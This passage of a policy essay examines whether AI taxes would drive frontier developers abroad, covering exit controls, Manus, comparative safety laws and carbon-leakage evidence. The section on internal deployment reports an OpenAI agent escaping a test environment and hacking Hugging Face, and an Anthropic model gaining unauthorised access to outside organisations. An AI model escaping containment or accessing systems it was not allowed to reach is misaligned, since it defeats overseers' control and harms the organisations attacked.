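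Staff can resign and start again abroad, and the essay accepts that exit controls would not prevent this. The staff would have to leave behind the weights, the code and most of the money, and Redwood thinks what they remember would not be enough to compete with the developers that stayed. This is probably right for the first year or two, but it is less certain after that, because weights go out of date quickly and a new company with good researchers mainly needs investors and chips. The government could refuse the company chips, but it would have to decide to treat a foreign start-up as a threat just because of who worked there.

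For a tax, the most serious objection is that the president might sympathise with the companies. Redwood assumes the president wants to keep AI in America. But if Congress passed an equity levy over his veto, he might be happy to let developers use the threat of leaving against it. An exit control that depends on the executive would then be of little use. Congress could write one into the tax law, but it can't easily make a president enforce it. The Diffusion Rule, for example, stayed in the regulations for 18 months after the government stopped applying it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, concluded, according to Pillsbury, that a blanket decision not to enforce such a rule can itself count as a rule that Congress may review, but this conclusion didn't bring the rule back.

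### Trump and the Finnish data centres

Trump has objected even to an American company building abroad. In September, Google announced that it would invest €13 billion in four Finnish data-centre sites in 2027 and 2028, with power from a nuclear plant and new wind farms (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google will invest €13bn in four Finnish data centre sites*). Within a week, Trump posted that he was not happy about the plan and wanted Google to change its mind. He said the company had chosen Finland because American permits were too difficult to get, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026). If he is right, permitting delays rather than taxes were pushing data centres abroad.

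Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said the next day that he was "not very worried" (Suopanki (2026), in *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi*). Google showed no sign of withdrawing. In late October its Finnish manager apologised for the company's felling of about 250,000 trees at one of the planned sites (Stanciuc (2026), in *Google Finland cleared about 250,000 trees for a planned data centre*).

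On November 20 Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on companies that build data centres abroad. He mentioned a planned data centre in Finland and said his administration would not allow it (Mollman 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He also said companies could build abroad if they paid, so it is unclear whether he meant a ban or a tax. The White House repeated his remarks in a summary but published no policy that day (Stan 2026, *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*). By early December it had not announced a measure to carry out the threat.

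Trump would need Congress to impose the tax, and since the tariff ruling he can't get around that by declaring an economic emergency. He could more easily stop the data centre altogether, by having the Commerce Department require licences for chips going to Finland and then refuse to grant them. This would be a drastic way to treat an ally, and it would bother Google much more than a $100 million tax bill.

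If Congress did pass such a tax, it could support a tax on data centres at home. A developer that owed 3 per cent of receipts in Virginia and the same in Finland would save no tax by building in Finland. But Trump's version would apply only to American companies, so a developer could avoid it by renting from a Dutch or Emirati data centre owner, and would have a new reason to become a foreign company. The tax would also apply to companies with no intention of leaving. The Express Tribune's *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026) names Equinix and Digital Realty, which run data centres in many countries because customers need fast responses. A tax based on where the customers are, as Senator Wyden's staff suggested for data centres in space, would avoid both problems.

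### China and Manus

China has gone further than the United States and undone a completed sale. Manus makes an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)). Meta bought Manus on December 29 for more than $2 billion. It had previously been worth about $500 million, so its investors profited greatly from the move.

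Chinese authorities began investigating Meta's purchase of Manus almost immediately. Meta said it "complied fully with applicable law", but in the spring Beijing blocked it on national security grounds. At the start of June, Meta shut Manus's staff out of its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had created with it since the sale. By early September, its founders were running it as an independent company again. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that its ownership was unsettled and that the Chinese technology company Tencent might become its largest shareholder.

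Beijing reversed Manus's sale to Meta but not the company's move to Singapore. It did so even though Meta is American and Manus was no longer registered in China. Manus's founders are Chinese, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, so both had reasons to comply that had little to do with Singapore's laws.

Manus was also about as easy to move as an AI company can be. It built its agent on other companies' models, so it had no frontier weights of its own and no large data centres. A Chinese developer such as DeepSeek would have much more to move, and Beijing would presumably care more about losing it.

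China can also restrict people's travel, which American law makes difficult. It has published no general travel ban for AI researchers, and the evidence comes from press reports. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company held their passports. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that China had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country while it reviewed the sale. If these reports are accurate, the limits are selective and informal, so a researcher may not know about one until it applies to them. They would also make it risky for a Chinese researcher working abroad to visit home.

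### The threat to leave as a bargaining tool

A government can ignore a developer's threat to leave if it can stop the developer from leaving. Redwood's essay concludes that developers will be unable to use such threats to bargain, although they have tried before. Their record suggests that the threats were not very serious, even when no exit controls were in place.

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI law. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. The law passed the following year, and OpenAI has since expanded its Dublin office. Altman had threatened to give up European customers, which would have freed OpenAI from the law but lost it a huge market.

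In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, arguing in part that it would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so that prediction went untested. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, and no frontier developer left. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied having such plans. The state's attorney general allowed the restructuring the next month after winning some concessions, and OpenAI stayed.

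In July 2024 Elon Musk threatened to move the headquarters of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, from California to Texas in protest at a state law about schoolchildren's gender identity, and he did. But he kept a large part of SpaceX's engineering in California, and the headquarters stayed in the United States.

These cases are too few to prove that developers always bluff. None was a response to a tax, and a 50 per cent equity levy might give a company much more reason to carry out its threat. But politicians should give little weight to a threat to move a whole frontier laboratory abroad. A threat to build the next data centre elsewhere is more credible, because the developer can carry it out with a single contract and, for now, often without a licence. A threat to leave California is more credible still, because federal exit controls don't apply between states.

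Exit controls can also give investors and future founders a reason to go elsewhere. If a developer can't leave, the government can take more from it without losing it, just as it can from the owner of a finished data centre. Chinese founders who saw what happened to Manus now have a reason to start in Singapore and never hire anyone in Beijing.

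## Would a developer that left face weaker safety rules?

A developer that left the United States wouldn't escape a general federal safety law, because Congress hasn't passed one. The federal government relies mostly on agreements. A June 2026 executive order lets developers give officials access to a model before release but doesn't require it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, has agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House accord that six companies signed in September is also voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

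In the US, the binding rules come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls this approach the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology.

### The rules in late 2026

The table covers only duties aimed at advanced AI. Privacy, copyright and liability laws apply as well.

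| Place | Binding duties | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | No general safety duties; occasional export orders | Companies under American export law |
| California | Publish a safety plan, report incidents, assess risks from internal use, protect whistleblowers; up to $1 million per violation | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ calculations |
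| New York (from January 2027) | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | Same thresholds as California |
| European Union | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, protect against theft; fines up to 3% of turnover | Anyone who sells a model trained with over 10²⁵ calculations in the EU |
| Britain | None; the government tests models by agreement | – |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia | None, apart from conditions attached to American chips | Data centres that import the chips |
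| Singapore | None; voluntary guidance | – |
| Japan | Cooperate with government AI policy; no penalties | Companies that develop or use AI |
| South Korea | Assess and reduce risks, report to the ministry; fines up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations that affect Korean users |
| China | Pass a security assessment before release; obey content and labelling rules | Services offered to the public in mainland China |

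CSIS finds that the European Union's rules cover more models and more kinds of risk and harm than any American state law. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May, it counts three models above California's compute threshold and about fifteen more that exceed only the European one. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so the true numbers are probably higher.

The penalties differ even more. If Anthropic earned $17 billion every quarter, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, the largest fine it could face in Europe would be about $2 billion. That is 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation and roughly 100,000 times South Korea's.

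The American laws are tougher on a few points. Illinois requires outside audits, which the European Union's AI Act does not. Europe's voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act, does call for outside evaluators, but it exempts developers who can't find suitable ones or whose model is similar to one already considered safe. The code also gives developers up to 15 days to report some serious harms, while New York gives them 72 hours.

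A developer that moved from San Francisco to Dublin, the most obvious choice for tax reasons, would face stricter rules. It would also face stricter rules in Beijing, where it would need the government's approval before releasing a chatbot and might have trouble leaving again. South Korea's duties resemble California's, though its fines are too small to worry a large company. London, Tokyo, Singapore and Abu Dhabi have weaker rules on paper than California.

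The US government can also be stricter than its laws suggest. According to CSIS, the export order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June barred access by anyone who wasn't an American citizen. A developer might prefer EU regulation if it minded unexpected orders more than compliance paperwork.

### Duties that follow the customer

The EU's AI Act applies to any general-purpose model that a company puts on the European market, wherever the company is established, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains. If a developer trained a model in Abu Dhabi and sold access in Paris, it would have to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, just as if it had trained the model in France.

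Whether California's law applies also depends on the size of the training run and the developer's revenue, and the law has no exemption for models trained elsewhere. A developer that moved to Texas but kept its Californian customers would probably still be covered. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest standard that the states have in common.

Safety rules are somewhat harder to enforce from a distance. The European Commission can demand documents and test a model over the internet, but it would need the UAE's consent to send inspectors to Abu Dhabi. Neither Europe nor California currently sends inspectors routinely to watch training runs at home, so governments would mainly lose the option of introducing such inspections later. That loss would matter much more if they decided that safety depended on counting chips or monitoring what the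 chips were doing.

Location also has a practical effect on the security of a model's weights. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to protect the model and the physical equipment it runs on, and this duty would still apply to a developer that moved to the Gulf. But the people guarding that equipment would answer to a different government, whose police or intelligence services might demand access. If the weights were stolen, a regulator in Brussels could fine the developer but could not recover them.

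American rules can also apply to data centres in the Gulf. When the Commerce Department approved large chip sales to companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia in November 2025, it attached security and reporting conditions. So a Gulf data centre with American chips may be subject to stricter security requirements than one in Texas, even though its host country has no frontier AI law.

Governments can test models from developers based abroad. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American models since 2024. But some of the most useful tests draw on classified knowledge about nuclear or biological weapons, and American officials would probably share less of it with a company based in Abu Dhabi. They would also have less influence over the company if it stopped cooperating.

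Whistleblower protection depends heavily on where people work. California law protects an engineer in San Francisco who reports a danger to the authorities, but one in Abu Dhabi would depend on local law and might lose a residence permit along with the job. CSIS describes whistleblower protection as cheap and highly effective, so losing it could be one of the more serious consequences of a move.

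### Models that never go on sale

A developer can use a powerful model for months before selling it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), Pistillo points out that developers might keep a model to themselves permanently and use it to design its successors. A rule about sales might never apply to such a model, but California's law would, because it explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

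The AI Act is less clear. Its duties cover a model's whole life, including development before release, if the developer eventually puts the model on the market. Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act also covers AI that a company uses only internally, but gives several arguments that it does. The Act applies to providers who put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". It also applies to organisations located in the EU that use AI systems.

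Both arguments depend on location. Suppose a developer uses an AI system to write its internal legal advice and never sells the system or the model behind it. Neither provision obviously applies if its lawyers use the system only in San Francisco, but both might if the company moves them to Dublin. On this reading, moving to Ireland would bring more of the developer's work under European safety law.

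The Act exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this as excluding a system that helps with both research and legal advice. A system used only to improve the next model would have a better claim to the exemption, even though this is one of the uses that worry safety researchers most.

The Commission is now testing how far its powers go. Last summer an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission's AI Office decided that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them requests for information (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*). Formal investigations could open in December or January, although the Commission says it is still assessing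 the companies' replies (Bloomberg, cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Both incidents happened during testing, so the companies can argue that the research exemption protects them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questions whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. If the Commission wins this argument, moving risky tests out of Europe will do little to help companies avoid European law, at least if they have European customers. If it loses, companies will know more clearly which work they can do without European supervision.

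### Regulate, evade, extend

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI regulation as a game between governments and companies in *AI regulation* (2025). Within one country it goes like this:

1. The government decides whether to regulate.
2. If it does, companies decide whether to comply or evade the rules.
3. If they evade, the government either extends its reach, for instance to anything that affects its citizens, or tolerates the evasion.
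4. Companies that still can't accept the rules withdraw from the market.

The game can therefore end in no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal. A company deciding whether to evade has to guess what the government will do in step 3.

Suppose a developer would have to spend $300 million a year to comply with a European rule, or $100 million to move the regulated work to a laxer country. If Europe tolerates the move, the developer saves $200 million a year. If Europe extends the rule to work done abroad, the developer pays for both the move and compliance, or $400 million a year. Moving saves money on average only if the chance of Europe extending the rule is below two-thirds. Withdrawing from Europe would make sense only if the developer's profit there were smaller than the cost of complying.

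The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, so a developer with European customers has little reason to move to avoid duties attached to sales. Moving is more likely to work for avoiding duties on internal use, where the Act's reach is unclear.

In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how its chatbot handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered DeepSeek, whose app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, to stop processing Italians' data.

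Regulators in Italy, France, Greece and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photos online, about €90 million in total between 2022 and 2024. The company had no European office, said it had no European customers, and reportedly didn't pay. A market-access rule has little force against a company that doesn't need the market. Today's frontier developers do need it, but a developer that made its money by using its models internally, for example to trade shares or design drugs, might not.

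When Lancieri and colleagues add other countries to their model, governments also compete for investment, and companies try to play them off against each other. Everyone might then follow the rules of the strictest large market, as Apple did when it adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after a European law. The researchers consider this unlikely for AI in the near future. They expect countries to keep their own rules for what they care about most, such as compute and training data, and to cooperate selectively on the rest.

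Lancieri and colleagues also think companies might move *to* the United States for its light regulation. They cite President Trump's January 2025 order, which cancelled several of the previous administration's safety measures. The three state laws have since made the country somewhat stricter, but a developer looking only for weak rules would still have less reason to leave the United States than to leave Europe.

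### Lessons from pollution

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome "might move development to jurisdictions with fewer regulatory restrictions", but it doesn't name a developer that has done so. Economists have studied for decades whether polluting industries move for the same reason, and they call a country that attracts such industries with weak rules a pollution haven.

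The economist Rema Hanna (2010) studied American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. Under the Clean Air Act, factories in counties with dirty air face stricter rules, so some companies were regulated much more heavily than others in the same industry. Hanna found that regulation led companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent. But the heavily regulated companies didn't particularly favour developing countries, where environmental rules were usually weakest.

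Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries between 1977 and 1986. They found that net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most, after correcting for factors that can hide the effect of regulation in a simple comparison. One such factor is that governments may be more lenient with industries already struggling against imports. For the average industry, regulation accounted for about a tenth of the growth in trade.

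The clearest example of a pollution haven comes from lead. In 2009 a new American standard cut the permitted level of lead in the air by 90 per cent. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen (2022) found that exports of used car batteries to Mexico then rose sharply, and Mexican recycling plants increased production. Health at birth worsened among babies born within two miles of those plants, relative to babies born slightly farther away. The rule had moved some of the harm to another country, as people fear will happen with AI.

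However, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) tracked where 1,122 multinationals emitted carbon dioxide from 2007 to 2014 and found that the 261 companies covered by Europe's carbon market did not shift emissions out of Europe. This is a weak test, since carbon permits were cheap for most of that period and companies got many of them free.

Some of the difference is probably due to how easily an industry can move. Josh Ederington, Levinson and Jenny Minier (2005) found that pollution rules had more effect on trade in industries that were easier to move. Many of the most polluting industries are hard to move, so an average across all industries understates how much the mobile ones respond.

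Frontier development as a whole looks more like the immobile industries, because it needs so many chips and so much power. Safety duties are cheap compared with its revenue. If a developer employed 200 people at $1 million each just to comply, it would spend $200 million a year, or 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The pollution evidence suggests that a cost that small would cause very little relocation. A rule that delayed every new model by six months would be far more expensive, and might cause much more.

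But a developer could send a single regulated activity abroad, much as American companies sent old lead batteries to plants in Mexico. It might run a risky experiment in a rented data centre in Malaysia while keeping its headquarters, researchers and main training runs in America. This would be cheap and hard for outsiders to notice. The lead mostly harmed people near the Mexican plants, but an AI agent that escaped in Malaysia could attack computers in America.

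### What AI companies did about strict rules

When Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. To keep the market, OpenAI added privacy notices and a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and it restored the service about four weeks after the block.

Other companies delayed or withheld products in Europe. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its release in the United States and Britain, because Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months late and blamed a competition law. In 2024 Meta withheld models that could interpret images from European users, and wrote the exclusion into their licence. It complained mainly that it was unclear whether it could train on Europeans'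 data.

These delays affected where people could use AI but hardly changed where companies developed it. Google's withdrawal from China is an even clearer example. In 2010 it stopped censoring its Chinese search results and redirected users to its Hong Kong site, giving up most of a huge market. But it kept some engineers in China, and in 2017 it opened an AI research centre in Beijing.

None of these companies moved its development to a country with laxer rules. But the rules applied based on where customers were, so moving would not have helped. The companies' staying is therefore only weak evidence that strict rules don't drive developers away. Hardly any government has imposed a burdensome safety rule on frontier training itself, so nobody has seen how developers would respond to one. California's duty to manage risks from internal use comes closest, but it is easy to comply with.

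Companies have also changed the rules through lobbying, which is usually much cheaper than moving. Early versions of New York's law required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement after fierce opposition from industry. California's legislators added a similar requirement to their bill in July 2025 and removed it before the bill passed. The bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined includes that requirement.

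In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen described companies shaping which issues policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Threats to leave are one form of advocacy. Legislators who believe these threats may weaken safety rules even if no developer leaves.

### Choosing lax rules or accepting them

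A company that moves for tax reasons will not necessarily look for weak regulation. Dhammika Dharmapala and James Hines (2009) found that well-governed countries were much more likely to become tax havens. For a country with under a million people, improving the quality of government from Brazil's level to Portugal's raised the probability of being a tax haven from 26 to 61 per cent. Companies seem to want courts and officials they can trust as well as a low tax rate. Many American companies that moved their legal home abroad to cut their taxes found both in Ireland and Britain.

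Good government and strict AI rules don't always go together, however. Ireland has both, while Singapore is very well governed but has no binding frontier AI law. Large multinationals now face a minimum tax rate of about 15 per cent in Ireland, Singapore and the UAE, so a developer leaving to avoid an American tax might save roughly the same amount in any of them. It would then choose between them on other grounds, which could include safety rules.

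Electricity and speed would probably matter more to a departing developer than safety rules, since a year's delay costs far more than a compliance department. A developer that chose Abu Dhabi for its electricity would face weak safety rules there even though it hadn't sought them. The exception would be an equity levy like Senator Sanders's, because a developer might leave specifically to avoid the levy's public commission.

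A developer's reason for moving affects what the new host country could do, though it makes no difference to someone harmed by a badly guarded model. If the UAE adopted strict rules, a developer that came for weak ones might leave again, while one that came for electricity would by then be tied to its data centre and would probably comply.

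## Would foreign rivals gain even if nobody moved?

A tax could cause leakage even if no developer moved. A developer that stayed in San Francisco and obeyed every American safety law could still lose customers to a company in Beijing. If it raised its prices to cover the tax, some customers would switch to a foreign model. If it absorbed the tax, it would have less money for its next model, and it might lose the same customers a year later because that model was worse.

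The best argument against AI taxes is that a tax only American companies paid could bring Chinese developers customers and money, and perhaps eventually the lead. Chinese developers are only a few months behind and give away many of their models. Most of the obstacles to relocation don't weaken this argument, because no company has to move. But it holds only if enough customers switch because of the tax and their switching helps Chinese developers build more capable models.

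ITIF assumes something close to complete leakage, since it expects a compute tax to do "little to reduce the pace of global AI advancement".

### Chinese models in American companies

Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own servers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337 on an index that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The real gap may be larger, because American developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

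The gap may be smaller in cybersecurity. A November report by the Republican chairmen of two House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) cites an American developer's assessment of the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The developer found that the model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

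The chairmen also investigated why American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. The maker of the coding tool Cursor built its flagship model on one of Moonshot's, and this became public only when an outside developer noticed.

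These companies chose Chinese models without any AI tax pushing them. The chairmen attribute the trend to low prices, easy customisation and performance close to the best American models. They add that Chinese developers can keep prices low because state funds and subsidised compute help cover their losses.

But Airbnb and DoorDash downloaded the Chinese developers' weights for free, and Airbnb, at least, ran them on servers in the United States. If a tax drove another American company to do the same, an American cloud provider might earn more than Alibaba would. The switch also wouldn't give hackers anything new, since they can already download the same weights.

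Chinese developers may earn more from foreign users later. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

How much a tax would favour these models depends on its base. A tax on data centres in Virginia would make both Qwen and Claude more expensive to run there. A flat token tax might even favour American models if they cost more, because ten cents per million tokens would add 10 per cent to a price of $1 per million but only 1 per cent to a price of $10. An equity levy or a tax on American developers' profits would give Chinese developers a clearer advantage, because companies such as Moonshot would owe nothing.

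### What Chinese developers publish about safety

Leakage would matter less for safety if the rivals tested their models as carefully as American developers do. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety tests of 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers since 2021. SemiAnalysis could match results to only 31 models, and only nine had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, though the companies may have tested them privately.

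OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually publish safety results with each major model, and California now requires the largest developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The difference is probably real, but smaller than the 3.6 per cent figure suggests. The 857 models must include many small ones and minor variants, and American companies don't publish full safety reports for all of those either. Chinese chatbots also have to pass the government's security assessment, even if their developers publish no tests.

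American developers don't set a high standard for safety. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, had seven experts grade nine companies this summer. Anthropic led in five of the six areas (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*), but its overall grade was a C+ (Lianhe Zaobao, 2026, *调查：顶尖AI企业安全表现不佳 榜首Anthropic评级仅C+*). So a customer who switches from Anthropic's Claude to Kimi moves from a developer with mediocre safety practices to one that discloses much less about its own.

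### How much carbon leaked?

Governments have faced the same objection to carbon taxes for decades, so economists have measured how much leakage those taxes cause. The leakage rate is the increase in emissions abroad divided by the reduction at home. If a tax cuts a country's emissions by 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 20 tonnes as a result, the rate is 20 per cent and world emissions fall by 80 tonnes; at a rate of 100 per cent, they would not fall at all.

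*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed both model predictions and studies of what happened after governments introduced carbon markets. The predicted leakage rates ranged from about –8 to 90 per cent, with an average of 27 per cent. The studies found no statistically significant effect on international trade overall, but they did find that companies shifted some investment to places without a carbon price.

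Other studies have found moderate or small leakage. Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024), in *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing*, used satellite data on steel and cement plants in 140 countries and estimated a leakage rate of 13 per cent. Countries with a carbon price imported more, but there was no sign of them importing more from the dirtiest producers. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) found that 1,122 multinationals did not shift emissions out of Europe, and could rule out a leakage rate above 14 per cent within those companies. But Känzig, Marenz and Olbert, in *Global Spillovers of Carbon Taxes*, found that multinationals more exposed to European carbon prices increased emissions at their African subsidiaries, though the researchers think the increase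 was too small to undermine Europe's cuts.

Economists have observed less leakage than their models predicted, partly because emissions permits were cheap or free, which also weakened the study of multinationals. Even in 2021, the average steel or cement plant paid only about $11 per tonne emitted. Most studies of real companies also measure leakage through only one route, such as trade, so they would miss the effect of a fall in the world price of coal.

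The models can also give results that are too optimistic. Many are built on the assumption that capital can't move between countries, so they leave out the shift in investment that researchers later found.

This evidence makes ITIF's prediction of nearly complete leakage look unlikely for a small AI tax, but it doesn't rule out high leakage from a large one. Nobody has proposed an equivalent of free permits for AI developers. Customers can also switch AI models without paying shipping costs, which protect local cement producers from distant rivals.

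### An illustrative AI tax

How much use a tax shifts abroad depends on its rate, how much of it reaches prices, how strongly customers react, and where the departing customers go:

**Use gained by foreign models = American use × tax rate × share passed on × loss of use per 1% price rise × share of lost use that goes abroad**

Suppose customers use 1,000 units of American AI. The figures below are invented, and the tax is one that foreign models escape.

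| Case | Tax | Passed on | Use lost per 1% price rise | Share going abroad | American loss | Foreign gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tax | 3% | Half | 1% | 30% | 15 | 4.5 |
| Larger tax | 10% | Half | 1% | 30% | 50 | 15 |
| Larger tax, all passed on | 10% | All | 1% | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| The same, with easy switching | 10% | All | 2% | 60% | 200 | 120 |

The leakage rate is 30 per cent in the first three rows and 60 per cent in the last. In this simple model, a higher tax shifts more use abroad, but the leakage rate rises only when departing customers become more likely to choose a foreign AI model.

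Leakage measured in money could be much lower. If customers in the third row paid foreign developers for only a quarter of the 30 units, at 40 per cent of the American price, those developers would earn as much as an American company earns from 3 units, while American developers would have lost the income from 100.

Real customers seem less sensitive to price than the last row assumes. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost about 90 per cent less than equally capable closed ones. Yet open models consistently had less than 30 per cent of use, according to a passage quoted in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by whoisnnamdi. If a closed model costs $10 and an open one $1, switching saves $9 without a 10 per cent tax and $10 with it. A customer who hasn't switched to save $9 probably won't do so to save one more dollar.

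However, the best open models are no longer that much cheaper than the leading closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the open models cost between 30 and 60 per cent as much. If a closed model cost $10 and an open one $6, the same tax would raise the saving from switching by a quarter, from $4 to $5, and more customers would be close to switching.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a model's price rises by 1 per cent, its use falls by slightly more than 1 per cent in the short run. The response to a tax on every American developer would probably be smaller, because customers couldn't avoid it by switching from Claude to ChatGPT. Lisk (2026) finds that users switch much more readily between two open models, or between two closed ones, than between an open model and a closed one.

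Much of this evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where a buyer can change models by editing one line of text. Large companies may take longer to switch. DoorDash told the House investigators that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model but could replace most of the others almost immediately. Companies leaving an American model presumably face similar delays, so a permanent tax could cause more switching than short-run estimates suggest.

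Developers might also absorb the tax. *How should AI be priced?*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, uses an economic model to predict that when a cheap open AI model appears, closed developers cut prices for mid-range customers and keep them high for customers who need the best models. Developers would probably hesitate to pass a tax on to mid-range customers. Absorbing it would mean fewer customers switch immediately, but it would leave less money for new models. The table counts only the customers lost through higher prices, not the damage from lower investment.

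### Taxing the sale, or adjusting at the border

A government can prevent much of this leakage by taxing AI sales regardless of where the model was made. If access to Claude and access to Kimi both carry a 10 per cent tax in the United States, the tax gives neither an advantage there. But a sales tax doesn't reach models that are free to download. Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing for Qwen, so there is no sale to tax. A token tax would apply to this use only when a cloud company runs the model.

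Border adjustment gets a similar result from a tax on production. The government taxes imports as if they had been made at home. Europe is introducing this for carbon-intensive goods such as steel. Clausing, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms*, list three reasons for border adjustment: to protect local producers, to reduce leakage and to encourage other countries to tax carbon themselves. A foreign government may prefer to collect the tax itself rather than let its exporters pay it to Europe.

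A charge on imports doesn't help American developers in Brazil, where a Chinese rival would still pay no tax. Ambec, Esposito and Pacelli (2024) find that border adjustment for carbon equalizes competition only in the home market, and that exporters need a refund to compete abroad. An American developer would also need a refund of the tax on access it sells to Brazilians. But if the tax was meant to slow dangerous training, the refund would partly defeat that aim.

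Adjusting a tax on training compute would be harder still. Officials would have to know how much compute Moonshot had used to train its model, and downloaded files don't pass through customs. Officials could charge a standard amount based on the model's abilities, but developers would dispute it.

Even a well-designed adjustment wouldn't stop all leakage. In the carbon models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, it lowered the predicted rate by about 8 percentage points, from an average of 27 percent. Some leakage remains partly because a carbon tax reduces demand for coal and oil at home, which makes them cheaper for everyone else. Similarly, if taxed American developers bought fewer chips, developers in Europe or the Gulf could buy more, though export controls would limit how many went to China.

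The House chairmen prefer restrictions that would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure, according to IANS. These would limit leakage in those areas whatever the tax, but they wouldn't affect Airbnb or customers abroad.

### Would a slower race be safer?

If developers expect to earn less from winning, they may spend less on racing, which would leave more time for safety research.

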